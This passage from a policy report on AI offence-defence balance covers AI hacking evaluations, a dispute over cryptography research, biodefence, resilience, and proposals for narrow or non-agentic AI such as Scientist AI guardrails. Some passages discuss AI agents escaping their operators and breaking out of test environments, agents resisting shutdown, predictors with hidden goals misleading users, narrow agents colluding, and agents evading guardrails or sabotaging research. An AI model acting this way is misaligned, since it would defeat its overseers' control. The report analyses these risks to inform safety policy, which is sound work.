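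The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. Some of that increase probably came from the extra money, because earlier models were already good at this work. The security company AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to show what Mythos could do. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, received reports of only one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's main advantage may be that it raises fewer false alarms overall and is better at judging which flaws are serious, which saves people time.

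If Epoch AI is right, a government could get much of Glasswing's benefit by paying for defenders to use models already on sale. Anthropic's restriction probably mattered more for denying attackers the ability to exploit flaws. That protection lasted about five months, until GLM-5.3's weights came out. A large software company can repair a lot of code in that time, but Schneier notes that many systems can't receive updates and that the owners of many others never install them.

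Glasswing also favoured organisations that already had good security teams. *The dual-use gap* warns that small organisations, local governments and the volunteers who maintain open-source software may not get the same tools, even if defensive AI improves faster than offensive AI. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) focuses on such organisations, which it calls "trailing-edge". Software fixes eventually reach many of them because they use the same browsers and operating systems as everyone else.

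From Buterin's point of view, another problem is that one company decided who would receive protection. Rival states may also object, since a model that can break into well-protected networks looks threatening to the Chinese government even if its owner uses it only to fix security flaws.

### Whether attack is improving faster than defence

In April, Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberate way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had broken into it on every completed run without human help. The table gives the times and costs from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest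 cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute's chief executive had expected the network to hold out much longer. The result supports OpenAI's judgement that both models have reached its "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI defines this level partly as the ability to attack well-protected targets in new ways when given only a general goal.

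The test still overstates what a criminal could do today. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found limits. The model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category.

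Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, argues that AI is currently increasing attackers' abilities faster than defenders' capacity to respond. In *The End-State Fallacy*, he accepts that AI may eventually check every line of code and repair flaws before anyone can exploit them, but he objects to the assumption that the next few years will resemble that future. He calls for a strategy of "Differential Defensive Cyber Acceleration" to get through the transition. His argument fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which attackers gain first even when defenders win in the end.

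Tests of AI models are weak evidence for Lahav's comparison, however, because they mostly measure attack. Only one of the tests in Epoch AI's index focuses explicitly on defence. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. Aspen Digital found signs that defenders may be gaining ground in software security.

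Records of real attacks are better evidence, and the recent ones are more worrying. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September software makers were publishing fixes at record rates and nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was reporting "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses. The NCSC partly blames cheap, capable open models.

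The main problem now may be getting people to apply fixes that already exist. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux project, whose software runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. Every organisation that uses the software then has to install the fixes without breaking anything else.

Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A criminal loses little if their AI agent crashes a victim's server, but a hospital's own agent could interrupt an operation by shutting down the wrong server, so the hospital will want to test the agent and have people approve its actions. Even if AI can find and repair a flaw in minutes, getting approval may take days.

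### Why biology is different

Defences against biological attack are physical and slow to deploy. A software company can send a fix to a billion devices in a day, but a new vaccine needs clinical trials, factories and people to give the injections. AI may speed up vaccine design much more than these later steps. Dario Amodei has written that biology has "an asymmetry between attack and defense", although he thinks future technology could shift the balance towards defence. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* quotes him and also mentions Rosalind Biodefense, an OpenAI project meant to speed up defensive work in biology.

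Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model fits biology poorly. Nobody can find every weakness in the human body and repair it permanently, and a vaccine against one virus may do nothing against the next. But some physical defences work even against viruses that nobody has identified. Clean indoor air is the best example. An air filter is also no use to an attacker, unlike a tool that finds software flaws.

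Several partial defences can also combine to stop an epidemic. If each infected person would normally infect three others, cleaner air that halved transmission would reduce this to 1.5, and the outbreak would still grow. If masks and home testing then cut transmission by another 40 percent, each person would infect only 0.9 others, and the outbreak would shrink. In a scenario by Buterin set in 2042, a similar combination ends a pandemic in two months, even though only about 60 percent of people follow the basic precautions.

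Fitting air filters in a country's schools, offices and trains would take years. A government that waited for proof that AI could help someone start a pandemic would probably act too late. Biological defence therefore needs either an earlier start or a longer delay in the spread of dangerous models than software defence does.

### The dispute over AI cryptography research

Cryptography protects online banking and private messages with mathematical problems that computers can't solve in a reasonable time. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The NSA, which both breaks codes and protects American systems, has since disputed such reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett,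 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the agency's role to "a secret regulatory regime".

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that researchers testing their unreleased models had separately used them to find serious weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported these to the government, which called on 2 December for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The weaknesses don't affect the US standards for these methods, and the companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

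The statement did not announce a pause. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that the companies have restricted access to the research, and *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods. The companies will also move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, rather than several years from now.

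There is a reasonable case for a pause. Until people have replaced the old cryptography, each new discovery mainly helps attackers, and a spy could steal a short description of a method much more easily than a model's weights. Replacing the cryptography also can't protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored.

The case against a pause is that other people will make the same discoveries. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume the results will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. China usually lags by about seven months. If that holds for cryptography, a Chinese laboratory could find these weaknesses by the middle of 2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have only just protected their own systems.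 Banks and government agencies with older systems will probably take longer.

A complete pause would therefore give little protection against the weaknesses the companies have already found, though it might keep new ones from leaking. A narrower restriction seems better. The companies could limit searching for further attacks on the old methods while continuing to test their replacements, since a flaw in a replacement would do much more damage once the whole internet had adopted it.

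### Whether resilience is enough

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would make resilience the main aim of AI policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a leading statement of the view that AI will change society only gradually, they argue that governments can't keep AI away from everyone who might misuse it. They would put most protections outside the model. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it is for marketing or fraud, so an email service that blocks suspicious messages may be a better defence than a model that refuses to write them. They also worry that restricting AI to a few companies would make society more fragile, because one failure or theft could do great damage.

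The incidents of summer 2026 support part of their argument. Martin reports that in most of them, the AI models got into real systems by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. Ordinary precautions would have stopped many of them, whether the intruder was a criminal or an AI agent that had escaped its operators. Such precautions also do little to alarm rival states, although they may block some of the routes those states' spies use.

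The case for resilience is much weaker against an opponent that briefly becomes far stronger. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* argues that even a temporary advantage can bring permanent control. If one country used a brief lead in AI to disarm another, better defences a few years later would not restore the loser's independence. A state that expected its advantage to be brief would also have a reason to attack quickly.

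An uncontrolled superintelligence would be harder still to stop. Buterin suggests it might hack computers, release a disease or manipulate people, and he proposes defences against all three. If each defence had a 90 percent chance of working, independently of the others, an AI that tried all three attacks would get past at least one defence 27 percent of the time. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* also leaves open whether defensive AI would be enough, even if researchers had learned to make AI follow its operators' intentions. If they had not, a country's defensive AI systems might have the same faults as the one they were fighting.

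Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reply that AI will not gain this much power so suddenly, because people control how quickly they adopt it. That may be true of hospitals and factories, but the AI Security Institute's results show that hacking needs little adoption. In eight months, the best models went from breaking into a weakly defended network to breaking into a hardened one every time. Many organisations keep their equipment for a decade or more, so they may need pacing or restricted access to give them time to catch up, even though Narayanan and Kapoor hope resilience will make most such restrictions unnecessary.

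## Building narrow or non-agentic systems instead

Defences may not be enough against an uncontrolled superintelligence, so some researchers want companies to build AI that can answer hard questions and do useful tasks but lacks the features that would let it pursue goals on its own.

### Tools, services and agents

The simplest alternative to a general-purpose agent is a specialised system. AlphaFold, for example, cut the time it takes to predict a protein's structure from months to minutes, according to CNAS's *Trump Must Rebalance America's AI Strategy* (2024), but it can't write a computer virus or run a business. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to make such a system. The first is to train it only on data for one task, or distil it from a general model. The second is to restrict what it can do, so that an AI that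 runs a laboratory robot controls nothing else.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed combining many specialised systems, an approach he called "comprehensive AI services". The Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A drug company might use one service to search the literature, another to propose molecules and a third to plan tests. Each would stop when its task was done. An agent told to cure a disease would choose its own steps and keep working, which could give it reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown.

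In a 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler described agents as useful products of AI technology that need not be at its centre. AI services can also include AI research, so this path could still lead to recursive self-improvement, and a country could still race to reach it first.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes a stricter limit. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues against building AGI and superintelligence and in favour of "Tool AI". The essay's website attributes the danger to the combination of high intelligence, generality and autonomy. Aguirre wants nobody to build such systems until developers can guarantee that they are secure. The rough ratings below show how the test would work.

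| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | High |
| Self-driving car | High | Low | Moderate |
| Chatbot that answers one question at a time | Low | High | High |
| Agent that runs a long research project | High | High | High |

Only the research agent fails the test. In TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, Aguirre said that most AI systems were tools that "sit there until you ask them to do something". That no longer describes frontier AI well, since companies now sell agents that work for hours without help.

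Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, wants to build AI that is still general and highly intelligent. His proposed "Scientist AI" would predict and explain events without preferring any outcome. Bengio and his colleagues would also restrict it to estimating probabilities.

### How Scientist AI would work

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine answers questions by weighing those theories. A theory gets more weight if it fits the data well and if it is simple. Each extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its initial weight.

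Suppose two theories about a chemical fit the evidence equally well, but one takes one more bit of information to describe. The simpler theory gets a weight of two-thirds and the longer one a third. If the simpler theory puts the chance that the chemical is harmful at 1 percent and the longer one puts it at 40 percent, the inference machine outputs about 14 percent. An ordinary neural network might use only the simpler theory and output 1 percent, with no warning that another explanation fitted just as well.

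Nobody can list every possible theory, so neural networks would have to approximate these calculations. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more compute, making the system more accurate and safer. By contrast, they expect agents to become more dangerous as they become more capable.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version of the design that concentrates on how to train the predictor without giving it goals. Developers would label most text as a record of what someone said. If a website claims that a vaccine is dangerous, the training data would record that the website made the claim, and the predictor would have to estimate separately whether the claim is true. This is meant to teach the predictor to explain human lies and ambitions without imitating them.

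Scientist AI would also learn from a fixed set of data, so training would never reward it for the effects of its answers on the world. By contrast, if developers rewarded a financial model whenever its public forecasts came true, it might learn to predict a bank's collapse because the prediction would make customers withdraw their money and cause the collapse.

### The argument that it would be safe

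Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The 2026 paper proves, under certain assumptions, that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If untrained predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

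The proof is simple, but nobody can directly calculate either number. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* should be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users, and the predictor monitoring it would have to miss the danger 100 times with each user. If 1 percent of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

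However, errors often have a common cause. If 1 percent of predictors consistently underestimate psychological harm, that same 1 percent could make all 10,000 errors. This doesn't disprove the theorem, which doesn't assume that errors are independent, but it means the tiny number is only weak evidence that *R* is small. Finding many dangerous predictors in one group could disprove the assumption, but failing to find them would not prove it.

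The theorem also covers only hidden goals in the predictor, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. The paper sets requirements for labelling the data but doesn't provide a finished method.

### Using a predictor to check agents

Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail that checks an agent's actions before the agent takes them. Suppose a hospital's AI agent is about to delete old files to free up space, and its instructions forbid it to endanger patients. The guardrail would estimate the chance that deleting the files would break this rule under at least one of several plausible interpretations. If that chance was above a limit chosen by people, the guardrail would block the deletion.

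The system would check its own answers in a similar way. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps will produce a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55 percent. It then estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this answer would cause serious harm, so the system gives no answer. The predictor also estimates the risk of not answering, because the decision depends on how much harm the answer would add.

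Small risks can add up even if the guardrail works perfectly on each action. An agent that takes 10,000 actions, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, has a 63 percent chance of causing at least one. The 2026 paper acknowledges the problem and suggests a risk budget for the whole period of use.

The guardrail also has to improve as frontier AI systems do. Bengio and colleagues write in their 2025 paper that it must be at least as capable as the AI it checks, or the agent might find a way round it. They would start by adapting existing language models, which is quicker but gives weaker guarantees because those models have already learned to imitate people.

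### What LawZero has built

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In July 2026, it had about 40 staff and had not decided what its eventual product would be, according to Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026). Its immediate aim was to build a guardrail for other companies' models. LawZero (2026) also announced in July that Nvidia had donated compute to train and test the main components at scale. In September, The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reported that Canada and Germany had given LawZero CAN$300 million.

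None of the three works on LawZero's research page reports a trained Scientist AI. One is an experiment on existing open models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The researchers disturbed the models' internal activity at one sentence, then asked them to identify the sentence. The models did this easily, often with perfect accuracy. Developers have used one of these types of disturbance in training, so the researchers suggest that models might be able to notice when they are being trained. This is a reason not to trust an AI just because it behaves well in training, but it doesn't show that Scientist AI, Bengio's alternative, would work.

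### Small models as insurance

Defence analysts have different reasons to support specialised systems. President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security concentrated on large frontier models. Jack Corrigan of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology objected in DefenseScoop's *America goes all-in on Big AI*. He argued that large models would be hard to run on the government's fragmented computer systems, and that supporting a few big companies could lock the United States into an expensive method. Export controls were meanwhile encouraging China to look for approaches that needed less compute, so the next breakthrough might happen there. CNAS recommended that Washington support frontier models and other uses of AI equally.

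Corrigan's suggestion that larger models were reaching their limits now looks wrong, because general models have improved very quickly since then. The strongest Chinese models are also large and general, so China hasn't yet surprised the United States with a completely different kind of AI.

The case for narrow systems as insurance is stronger because it doesn't depend on frontier models failing. A small model could run on a drone and keep working when an enemy jams the drone's radio link. Armed forces that use several unrelated models are also less likely to have one hidden flaw affect all their systems at once. But an enemy that captures a drone may also get the model's weights.

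This strategy would do little to prevent loss of control, because the government would buy small models in addition to frontier ones. Drexler's services or Aguirre's tools would reduce that risk only if they replaced the most dangerous agents.

### Which threats would shrink

Narrow systems offer the most protection against loss of control. AlphaFold couldn't break out of a test environment the way agents did in 2026, and neither could a Scientist AI that worked as designed. But a Scientist AI with a hidden goal might mislead the people who relied on its answers. Several narrow agents might also collude, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge.

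The benefit is much smaller for weapons of mass destruction. A model that only designs viruses is very narrow, but it could supply the skill a terrorist lacks. A government would have to restrict that model while allowing others, such as a legal assistant that knows no biology. Scientist AI would know both biology and law, and Bengio and colleagues list bioweapons, explosives and propaganda among its possible misuses. Its guardrail might block a terrorist's question, but someone who stole the weights could run the predictor without the guardrail.

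Narrow AI could also produce a decisive weapon. Systems that find submarines in sensor data or guide missiles could undermine nuclear deterrence without having goals or any knowledge beyond their task. Human control over such a weapon prevents one kind of accident but doesn't make the weapon less useful for a surprise attack.

A ruler could use narrow systems to recognise faces and search private messages for signs of dissent, although people would still have to make the arrests and run the government. General agents could take over more of that work, so avoiding them would make a coup somewhat harder, but it would do little against a ruler who already controlled the police.

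The effect on rivalry between states depends on whether other countries also hold back. If the United States used only tools and China used agents, China might gain an economic and military advantage. Aguirre's later essay "Control Inversion" argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it to their makers. That is a good argument against racing to build a system nobody can control. It is less persuasive about today's agents, which already give their owners useful abilities, and accepting it would not protect a country if a rival built the uncontrollable system anyway.

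### Whether agents would win anyway

The main economic objection is that a tool has to wait for people. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and AI needs ten seconds for each. An agent finishes in about 17 minutes. If a person spends five minutes reviewing each step, it takes more than eight and a half hours. A company using the slower method could lose customers, and an air-defence unit could lose a battle. Bengio and colleagues accept that competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous AI.

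Proponents of Scientist AI reply that many of the benefits don't require an agent. In medical research, two theories might predict the same effect of a drug on most patients but different effects on people with a rare gene. Scientist AI could recommend testing the drug on cells with that gene, because the result would show which theory is better. People or ordinary laboratory equipment could then run the test. In such research, the experiment itself is often the slow part, so waiting for human approval may add little delay.

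Greater trust could also make up for some of the lost speed. Patriquin reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI. A bank might therefore prefer a slower system that it could insure and whose decisions it could explain to regulators. Bengio and colleagues hope that governments will agree on limits more easily if safer systems can provide many of the benefits.

These replies are most convincing for science and other work where mistakes have serious consequences. They are less convincing for programming, where an agent can test its own work quickly and companies already pay for the time it saves. LawZero's immediate plan reflects this demand for agents, since a guardrail would make other companies' agents safer without replacing them.

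### Turning a predictor into an agent

Even if companies sold only predictors, customers could build agents from them. A simple program could use a predictor to estimate which of 1,000 possible actions was most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, add the result to the predictor's next input and repeat. The whole system would pursue the customer's goal even though the predictor had no goals of its own. The system might also favour actions that looked good only because the predictor had misjudged them.

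Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and want guardrails, security and laws to prevent dangerous uses. They also think an agent is safer when its goal is written in ordinary code that people can inspect than when it is hidden among billions of weights. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the organisation is itself researching agentic extensions.

An honest operator who can read the goal can correct or remove it, but this does not help when the operator is the danger. A company that kept the predictor on its own servers could look for suspicious chains of questions. These would be fairly easy to recognise because Scientist AI keeps no memory between questions, so the customer's program would have to resend the history each time. The company would lose this protection if it published the weights or someone stole them.

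Some supporters of Scientist AI also think the world may eventually need agents. The 2025 paper suggests that a safe superintelligent agent might be necessary to defend people against an uncontrolled one. It proposes using Scientist AI to investigate whether anyone could build such an agent safely, because an untrusted agent might sabotage the research.

### Defining "narrow" in law

A law against dangerous combinations of abilities would need to define how much of each ability is too much. A very good programming model can also find security flaws, automate an office and help build better AI, even though writing software seems like one domain. A company that sells such a model only to programmers could call it narrow. Defining "precursor" traits in a bill to ban superintelligence would be similarly difficult.

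Drexler's limits on resources and time are easier to measure, but easy to evade. If the law required every service to stop after an hour, a customer could save its work and restart it. After 100 restarts, the service would have worked for more than four days. To prevent this, a regulator would have to treat those sessions as one task, even if the customer spread them among several suppliers.

An advantage of Aguirre's test is that it forbids only systems that score highly on all three properties. Regulators could begin with the clearest cases, such as a frontier agent that runs research projects for days, and leave AlphaFold and self-driving cars to existing rules. Disputes about borderline systems would remain, but they wouldn't prevent a government from acting on the most capable ones.

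The law would also have to cover how people use a model. The same weights can power a chatbot that answers one question or an agent that works all week, so a test of the model alone wouldn't distinguish them. This would make an international agreement especially hard to verify. Inspectors could repeat some of a data centre's calculations to confirm that it was running an approved predictor, but the program that turned the predictor's answers into actions might be running on a laptop in another building.
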